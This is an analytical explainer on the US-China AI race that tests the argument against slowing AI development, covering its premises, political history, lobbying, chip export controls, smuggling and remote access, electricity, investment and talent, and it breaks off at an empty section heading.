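# The US-China AI Race and the Argument That Slowing Down Hands Rivals an Irreversible Lead

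## The argument against slowing down, and where it came from

The US-China AI race is the competition between the United States and China to build the most capable artificial intelligence and use it in business, government and war. Private companies do most of the building. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Both governments fund research, buy AI systems and write rules for them, and since 2022 the US government has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China.

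Many American officials and company leaders believe that a country which slows its AI development while its rival carries on will fall behind for good. This no-slowdown argument returned to the news in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, replied that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China, according to Qi (2026) in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

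A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training and running one takes computing power, or compute, which comes mainly from specialised chips. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them. Others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine a model's output) anyone can download, run and modify.

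Many developers are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than people at nearly all such tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests it could be as far beyond us as we are beyond frogs or fieldmice.

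### Five premises

Speakers rarely set the no-slowdown argument out in full. Written down, it has five premises:

1. Leading in AI brings great power.
2. The present lead is small enough to lose.
3. A lost lead cannot be regained.
4. The rival will not slow down.
5. Slowing down would cost more than the lead: the leader would give up more time than it has in hand.

Together, these five premises imply that a country that slows down hands its rival lasting power over it. The conclusion needs all five. If AI is just a big industry like pharmaceuticals, the country in second place loses money but keeps its independence. If the leader is many years ahead, it can delay somewhat and stay ahead. If followers can catch up, the harm from losing the lead is temporary. If the rival would slow down too, the gap stays roughly the same. And if the delay is shorter than the lead, the leader stays ahead.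 For example, a country that is eight months ahead and spends three months on safety testing still leads by five.

Moderate doubts about each premise therefore add up. If each of the five premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is only about 33 per cent. However, the premises are not really independent, because a rival is less likely to hold back the more power AI brings. A 33 per cent chance would still matter, since a government would give up a good deal to avoid a one-in-three chance of permanent subordination. Later sections test the premises separately, because strong evidence for one does not establish the others.

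Turning the conclusion into policy takes two more steps. The first is to show that the proposed rule would actually slow anyone down. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) identifies and rejects three assumptions behind using the race to argue against regulation: that speed buys a durable lead, that regulation holds innovation back, and that racing without safeguards makes a country safer on balance. The assumption about innovation is easy to overlook. If a reporting duty takes a company two weeks of paperwork, it gives a rival very little to exploit, so an argument against slowing down does not apply to it.

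The remaining step is to compare the dangers, because a country might rather come second than cause a disaster. US defence secretary Pete Hegseth has made that comparison openly. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes his view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it.

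### Versions for Washington, Beijing and everyone else

The version of the argument with the most detailed mechanism circulates among American AI researchers and company leaders. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls it the dominance doctrine and breaks it into stages. First, AI systems take over the research that produces better AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Progress then compounds, and any gap between leader and follower widens. The leader uses its better AI to build new weapons and defences and to expand industrial output greatly, until it has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. It can then stop every other AI programme by threat or force.

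On this view, even a very short lead matters. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* found many readers in Washington, wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI improved itself fast enough. Amadori and colleagues also cite an Anthropic investor pitch deck, in which the company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". That forecast was about companies rather than countries, but the reasoning is the same.

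Politicians put the point more broadly. "If America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere", said Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats. Vice President JD Vance has worried that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and in September 2026 President Donald Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In these statements, all three stress how much is at stake, but none explains why the loser could not recover, which is the part of the argument that most needs a reason.

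Beijing makes the argument as a country trying to catch up. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives the official account of a meeting that year at which Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that faster AI development would affect whether China could seize the opportunities of a new technological revolution. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) covers a second session on AI, in April 2025, at which Xi said China had to face its shortcomings, redouble its efforts and "seize this critical moment and win superiority in the field of AI". In both accounts, the danger is a missed opportunity, and Xi doesn't describe a point after which the loser can never catch up. He also asks both times for AI to be safe and controllable. How far Beijing's actions amount to racing is a separate question.

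Chinese commentators have their own version of the premise that the rival will not slow down. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst whom Qi interviewed about the American slowdown proposals, said of the US companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

Countries other than the United States and China have no lead to lose, so the warning for them is that they will fall too far behind to catch up. European journalists and officials often repeat it. Batista Cabanas and Heinz (2026), in *The AI race can Europe catch up to the US and China*, count 40 foundation models (large general-purpose models) from the United States, 15 from China and three from Europe, and find the European Union behind on nearly every measure except regulation. CEPA's *The Washington Effect Europe Weighs Pausing the AI Act* describes leaders who wanted to delay the EU's AI law because they feared that rapid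 American progress would leave the continent "in the dust". American officials have encouraged this fear. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vance told foreign governments that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry".

When Europeans speak of falling behind, they often mean slow adoption. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, has said that Europe lost ground in the first digital revolution because it adopted new tools too slowly, according to Invezz's *Is Europe finally getting serious about AI?* (2025). A country can speed up adoption without building a frontier model. The economist Philippe Aghion, interviewed for DW's *AI* (2026), thinks Europe can still catch up if it gets better research funding and more venture capital.

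### Is there a finish line?

The argument against slowing down depends partly on whether the AI race has a finish line. *AI Race*, an article by Prasad and Welch in the newsletter ChinaTalk, distinguishes definite races from indefinite ones. A definite race, such as a marathon, has a clear end, positions along the way hardly matter, and the result is permanent. An indefinite race has no end, each side's position matters all the time, and either side can reverse a loss. Prasad and Welch illustrate the indefinite kind with the joke about two hikers and a bear, in which the faster hiker only has to outrun the other hiker, not the bear. Their historical example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, when each country could respond to the other's new battleships by building more of its own.

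Prasad and Welch class AI as an indefinite race but still want the United States to stay ahead. First, a country that gets transformative AI early might grow so much faster that the gap in national income keeps widening, and the richer side wins long wars. In the Second World War, the Allies' industrial base eventually overwhelmed opponents who had started with better equipment and tactics. Second, leaders who expect their position to worsen may decide to fight while they can, a pressure that the historian Nick Mulder calls "temporal claustrophobia". He cites Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 as an example. If China caught up in AI but expected to fall behind again, Xi might believe his chance to attack Taiwan would soon pass. Prasad and Welch would make an exception to staying ahead only if concerns about existential safety became overwhelming.

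This is a reasonable case against falling behind even briefly. It gives much weaker support to the claim that a lost lead can't be regained, because under Prasad and Welch's definition the loser of an indefinite race can recover. Only the ever-widening income gap would make the loss permanent, and such a gap would amount to a finish line.

Law professors Arbel and Tokson also see no finish line, and they conclude that the race is not worth running. They argue that knowledge about AI leaks quickly, so being ahead brings small, temporary benefits. The leader could make its position permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening annihilation. They think officials who mean this by "winning" should say so publicly. The two pairs of writers agree that the contest has no finish line. Comparing it to a race cannot settle their disagreement,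 which is about how much harm a rival could do during a year or two in the lead.

### How the race became official policy

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fear of losing to China in AI back to 2017. That July, China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China aimed to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council wanted to build a "first-mover advantage" for China. It also acknowledged that China was weak in high-end chips and had produced too few major original results.

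In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of a race could itself tempt developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. US policy nevertheless moved toward competing with China. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wrote that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". It asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

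The turn to containment came in 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces it to the merging of two ideas. Researchers worried about anyone misusing AI had proposed controlling compute, since chips are physical goods that few firms make. Foreign-policy officials were looking for choke points, technologies that a rival needs and cannot easily replace. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, linked advanced computing to national security in a speech that autumn, and in October the administration imposed broad export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China.

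OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. Transformer describes how three beliefs then spread among officials: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently. By late 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, was recommending "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

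The second Trump administration still described AI development as a race but changed what winning meant. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with a race for "global dominance" and likens it to the space race, though several of the officials responsible for AI policy doubted that AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". For David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, victory meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, cloud services and models. This changed the argument against slowing down more than its proponents acknowledged. If the goal is market share, a lost lead is permanent only if customers cannot switch suppliers later, and the case that it would be permanent has little to do with AI that improves itself.

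### Contracts, lobbying and motive

Companies have used the argument to sell their products. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The day after attending Trump's 2025 inauguration, he ran a full-page newspaper advertisement with the words "America Must Win the AI War". Alex Karp of Palantir, a defence software company, made similar appeals. The Defense Department's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Transformer reports that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion around this time and that Scale AI received a $249 million deal in 2022. Warnings about China may have helped win these contracts, but the timing does not prove it.

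In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

The argument has been used against regulation for longer. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would put American firms behind Chinese ones. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, found the same claim among the main arguments against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust bills in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. When California considered SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests of powerful models before release, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Advertisements in 2025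 for a ten-year ban on state AI laws carried much the same message. Some speakers instead treated regulation itself as Chinese. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of congressional hearings, quotes a chief executive who cautioned senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place".

People who stand to gain from the argument can still be right, and Transformer grants that some advocates are sincere. Commercial interest is also a poor predictor of what a company will say about China, because companies have used the same race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites it as a reason to keep advanced chips out of China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, has answered that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, which is as consistent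 with believing the argument as with promoting it for profit. The critics have financial ties too. Transformer's main funder also paid for two of the think tanks that, by Transformer's own account, shaped the Biden administration's approach to China.

A speaker's motive matters most when listeners have to take the speaker's word. In 2017, nobody outside the intelligence agencies could check Altman's claim about a secret Chinese project, so his stake in the answer was a good reason to doubt him. But without trusting anyone who has something to sell, outsiders can measure, or at least estimate, the size of the American lead, how fast followers catch up and how much harm a delay would do.

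## Chips, electricity, money and people on each side

The size of the American lead depends partly on the resources each country can put into AI. The United States has far more computing power and private capital. China generates more than twice as much electricity and runs five times as many factory robots.

Analysts usually count computing power in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and a chip that does arithmetic twice as fast counts as two H100s. *Geopolitics of AI*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the hardware behind AI, gathers many such counts. A separate Epoch AI study models the output of Nvidia and its main Chinese rival, Huawei. Chan's *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* gave a House committee figures on money and energy in April 2026. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from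 the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the two countries' electricity output and robots.

| Input | United States | China | Source and main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI computing power since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI; customs data can miss smuggled chips |
| AI chip output in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) | Epoch AI; a model's median, one company per country |
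| Electricity generated in 2023 | less than half of China's | about 9,500 terawatt-hours | CSIS; covers all uses, not only AI |
| Planned investment | $650 billion in 2026 (four companies) | $53 billion over three years (Alibaba) | Chan; plans can change, and the periods differ |
| Chinese researchers' share at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, 2022 | no matching figure | up to half | Chan; old, and silent on where they work |
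| Factory robots in 2024 | 393,700 | 2,027,200 | CSIS; counts machines, whatever they can do |

### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, even including the chips China makes itself. Other methods produce similar estimates. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at around 11 per cent, measured in gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's older count of large chip clusters, for May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15 per cent. That dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's cluster performance, according to *US vs China*, a website that compiles these figures. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's cluster data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because China discloses so little.

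Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Some of their machines are outside the United States, so this figure does not measure how much computing power is located in the country.

A sevenfold gap in computing power equals about 20 months of growth at the world's recent rate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and its growth at 3.3 times a year since 2022. China probably has about 2 million H100-equivalents, judging by Epoch AI's estimates, and Huawei's entire 2026 output would add less than half that amount. Without large imports, China can't match the world's growth rate, let alone exceed it.

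Individual sites show the same difference in scale. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Its capacity is 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Huawei site will hold 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

The United States is vulnerable in Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A war or blockade there would cut off Nvidia's supply. It would also hurt China, whose economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the American economy, according to Epoch AI.

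### Huawei against Nvidia

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, Huawei's would provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's, and no more than 6 per cent at the edges of Epoch's confidence intervals. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter controls, cites another analysis's figures of 4 per cent for 2026 and 2 per cent for 2027. Epoch estimates about 1 per cent for 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese-made memory.

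The two companies don't account for all of either country's AI chips. Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, plans to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, and Google and Amazon design their own chips in the United States. Including these chips would change the ratio, but the two sides would still be far apart.

Huawei's first bottleneck is lithography, the use of light to print circuits on silicon. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints much finer patterns. The Dutch company ASML makes them but cannot sell them to China. SMIC, the Chinese firm that manufactures Huawei's chips, therefore uses older machines that need several passes to print a single layer, which raises costs and ruins more chips. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million.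 Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a twofold advantage until at least 2030. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

The more urgent shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before new American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in volume. About 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 will use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use slower, more ordinary memory, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled stacks.

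Epoch AI breaks the gap between Nvidia and Huawei into the amount of usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) each company has and the computing power it gets from each gigabyte. Counting only Chinese-made HBM for Huawei, Nvidia has 73 times as much memory in 2026 and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so the total gap is still about 100 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

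These forecasts depend on outside analysts' guesses about Chinese memory factories. They also use a measure that overstates Nvidia's lead for some work. H100-equivalents compare peak arithmetic speed, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, but running a finished model often depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output is forecast to rise from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028. Huawei can also link thousands of chips into one system, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72, although sending data between distant chips may slow the work.

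Software, however, makes Chinese chips harder to use for training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and says Chinese developers will probably prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

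### How the export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. Exporters need a licence to send chips above a set performance level to China. The requirement extends to many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so it covers Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS turns down nearly all licence applications, while under case-by-case review it can approve those that meet its conditions.

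The first broad US export controls, issued on 7 October 2022, blocked Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China and restricted chipmaking equipment, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, these rules had two faults. Officials relied heavily on interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data, which manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after sale. Officials also underestimated how much a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

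In November 2023, BIS changed the performance limits and began requiring licences for chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they received the chips. It tightened the rules again in December 2024 and added 140 companies and other bodies to its restricted list, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* records.

Nvidia responded to the 2023 limits by making the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market. When the US tightened controls on the H20 in 2025, official exports paused. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter it reported that August, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei then overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

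In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* loosened US export rules by moving certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chips include Nvidia's H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic speed and has more memory. The H200 does arithmetic about twice as fast as Huawei's best chip of 2026. Under the revised policy, an independent laboratory must test every shipment, the buyer must screen remote users, and the exporter must show that American customers will not lose supply. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

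Companies applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Some approvals were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. If most of the approved chips are H200s, they would provide about as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026.

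The records mark the chips "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), and in July Kessler told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China's import restrictions are part of the reason. China let in the first H200s in August, case by case, for ByteDance and Tencent. Most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

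### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the company had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Nvidia and the US Justice Department are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

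Epoch AI estimates, largely from indictments and press investigations, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Trade statistics give some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) had already judged smuggling large enough to undermine the controls significantly.

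Chinese companies have had a simpler and mostly legal way round the controls, which is to rent Nvidia chips in a data centre abroad, in Malaysia for example, and use them over the internet. BIS regulates the movement of goods, and these chips never enter China. This was generally allowed as late as April 2026, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls it "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to give BIS clear authority over remote access, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains.

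BIS acted before the bill became law. Its rule of 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply controlled chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. An operator can't avoid it by splitting a job among linked sites. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

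Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", so the penalty applies to their next purchase of chips. This should work well against operators who need regular upgrades, but less well against those who already have the chips they want. As of early December 2026 the deadline had not passed, so there is little evidence on how well the rule works.

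### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics say the controls have pushed China to build its chip industry faster than it otherwise would have, and Chan partly agrees. Nvidia held at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips had nearly 41 per cent. After the American restrictions, Beijing made self-sufficiency a priority across the whole supply chain, and its latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" in semiconductors. Chinese developers have also had to work closely with Huawei and Cambricon, which helps those companies find and fix faults in their software.

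Anthropic argues that the controls have not had this effect. China began its large state chip programmes years before 2022, and Chan dates one plan for semiconductor leadership to 2014. Anthropic also quotes a Chinese cloud executive who dismissed the worry that American chips would slow self-sufficiency. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has an interest in restricting their supplies, but the history is easy to check.

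Market share is weak evidence for either side, because Huawei's share rises when Nvidia has to stop selling, even if Huawei makes no extra chips. Some of the chips in that 41 per cent also contained foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies. Huawei's own production is better evidence. It is nearly doubling in 2026, from 800,000 chips to 1.5 million, and about two-thirds of the new total uses memory that Chinese firms can supply.

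Export controls on chips and on chipmaking equipment have different effects. Blocking Nvidia's sales gives Huawei more customers and money, which encourages Chinese production. Blocking lithography machines and other equipment limits how many chips Huawei's suppliers can make and how good those chips are. The claim that controls speed up China's chip industry is fairly convincing for effort and demand, but much less so for output, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia until at least 2028. A working Chinese EUV machine could change that after 2030. Huawei is also developing a way to stack processor layers, which it plans to use in AI chips from 2030.

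### Electricity

China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to Chan, and in four years has added as much capacity as the entire American grid has. About 80 per cent of the 2025 additions were solar and wind, which run at full power only part of the time, so the capacity figure overstates the extra electricity. Even so, AI needs only a small part of that electricity. The Horinger data centre uses 170 megawatts for its 81,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, all of China's AI chips would need about 4 gigawatts, not counting cooling.

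Electricity therefore does not hold Chinese AI back. Abundant power also makes it easier to run Huawei's large systems, which use more electricity than American ones for the same work.

The International Energy Agency expects data centres in the United States to use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than double the 2024 figure and about 9 per cent of national demand. New sites wait for permits and grid connections, and transformers and high-voltage equipment are in short supply. Power may become the main limit on the growth of American data centres, but in May 2026 chips were already scarce. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) called chip production a binding constraint on the pace of building. While chips remain scarce, extra power stations alone would not give American developers much more computing power.

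### Money

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba plans to spend more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is also a large buyer of chips, but it is private and does not publish full accounts. The largest state figure Chan gives is $138 billion, for a national venture fund with robotics as a key target. The fund covers several industries, and even if all of it went to AI, it would not close the gap because it will pay out over many years.

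The common comparison of private AI investment also exaggerates the difference. *US vs China*, citing Stanford's AI Index, puts that investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The Chinese total is less than one year of Alibaba's planned spending, so it evidently leaves out much of what companies spend on their own data centres. It is also a poor measure of state support, about 80 per cent of which comes from local governments.

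Money also buys less computing power in China. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's best chip of 2026 and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips provide about the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

American AI spending depends on investors' patience. CSIS calculates that, without spending on information equipment and software, the US economy would have grown by only 0.1 per cent in the first half of 2025, and warns that a fall in technology shares could spread. The six leading Chinese developers earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. They have less to lose in a crash, but also less income to spend on chips.

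### Researchers and factories

The evidence on people is limited. Chan reports that as many as half of the researchers at NeurIPS in 2022 were Chinese. That shows how many able researchers China produces, but many of them work for American universities and companies. The figure is also four years old, and hiring has changed a lot since. A better comparison would track researchers from their degrees to their current employers.

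Indirect evidence suggests that China isn't short of talent. Anthropic, which argues for keeping China behind, calls the staff of Chinese laboratories world-class and says their constraint is computing power. Chan points to published Chinese work on cheaper ways to train and run models, which American researchers recognise as original. Researchers at American universities are also short of computing power and have much less than those in companies.

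China's advantage in manufacturing is clearer. It has 2 million factory robots, and its suppliers already make batteries, motors and sensors for electric cars and smartphones, which are the same parts that go into robots. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. American companies lead in self-driving cars and in the AI models that control robots, but Chan doubts that they can scale up production as easily. China's manufacturing advantage matters most if the value of AI comes from physical work. It does little to help China train a frontier model, because a country that can build millions of robots may still lack the machines to print advanced chips.

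### What could change within two years

Permission to buy chips can change fastest. In January 2026 the United States loosened limits on sales to China, and in November it restricted remote access with a rule that took effect the day it was published. Smuggling could also fall quickly if enforcement improved. Investment can grow or dry up within a year, and data centres can expand within two years if their owners have chips and a grid connection.

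China's memory production will grow substantially by the end of 2028, but not enough to make the country independent. Analysts expect CXMT to raise its HBM capacity from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later, which would still leave Nvidia with 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei. New chip factories take years to build. China is unlikely to have its own EUV machines in production before 2030, and the United States is unlikely to match China's power construction or robot supply chain by 2028. Training new researchers also takes more than two years, though experienced ones can change employer or country in months.

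China therefore cannot quickly match American computing power through its own factories, and a pause in training new American models would not change that. Imports could narrow the gap much sooner. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Companies have already applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips in China, and Washington and Beijing would both have to approve for all of them to be delivered.

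## How committed each government is to winning

Chips and power stations show what a country can do in AI, but its government also has to want the lead enough to spend money and make sacrifices for it. The fourth premise of the no-slowdown argument, that the rival will not slow down, assumes that China's government does. Speeches are weak evidence of commitment, because a leader can promise victory without giving anything up. Budgets and binding orders are better. Sacrifices are the best evidence, because they show how AI ranks against a government's other aims, such as trade, popularity and control at home.

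### Washington's words and orders

Leaders of both American parties say the country must win. In his farewell address in January 2025, Joe Biden said that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing AI. At a Senate hearing that May, quoted by Abiri, the Republican Ted Cruz said "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Biden's senior staff had privately told Axios reporters much the same. They worried about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but every move "was calculated to keep China from beating us", according to the Axios account quoted in Transformer.

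President Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 were mixed. In September he said that "we are leading China, and all others" and would continue to, according to Rendall and colleagues. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents. Regulators had 60 days to write a legal definition, as part of an attempt to bring scattered state rules under federal control, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The same day, the White House secured a voluntary safety agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Nvidia and others. In early October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported.

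*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump was saying the two leaders had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". He has also said of superintelligence, "It may be too super." A forecast of American policy based on these remarks would have changed several times in three months. Renaming artificial intelligence "super intelligence" doesn't commit anyone to building anything, and *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry said it "respects the U.S. formulation".

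The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is firmer evidence. In it, the administration promised to remove regulatory barriers, fast-track data centres and other infrastructure, discourage state AI laws and buy more AI for the government, especially for the Defense Department. Most of these measures cost the Treasury little because they make it easier for private companies to build at their own expense. Four companies planned to invest $650 billion in 2026, while the Pentagon's AI request for 2024 was $1.8 billion. The Pentagon figure is older and may leave out classified work, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

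Washington has also not launched the Manhattan Project for AGI that a congressional commission had recommended, the most committed step available to it. Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also note that in early 2025 Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal, a group that included most of the government's AI specialists. A government that put AI above everything else would probably have exempted the specialists.

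### What Washington gives up

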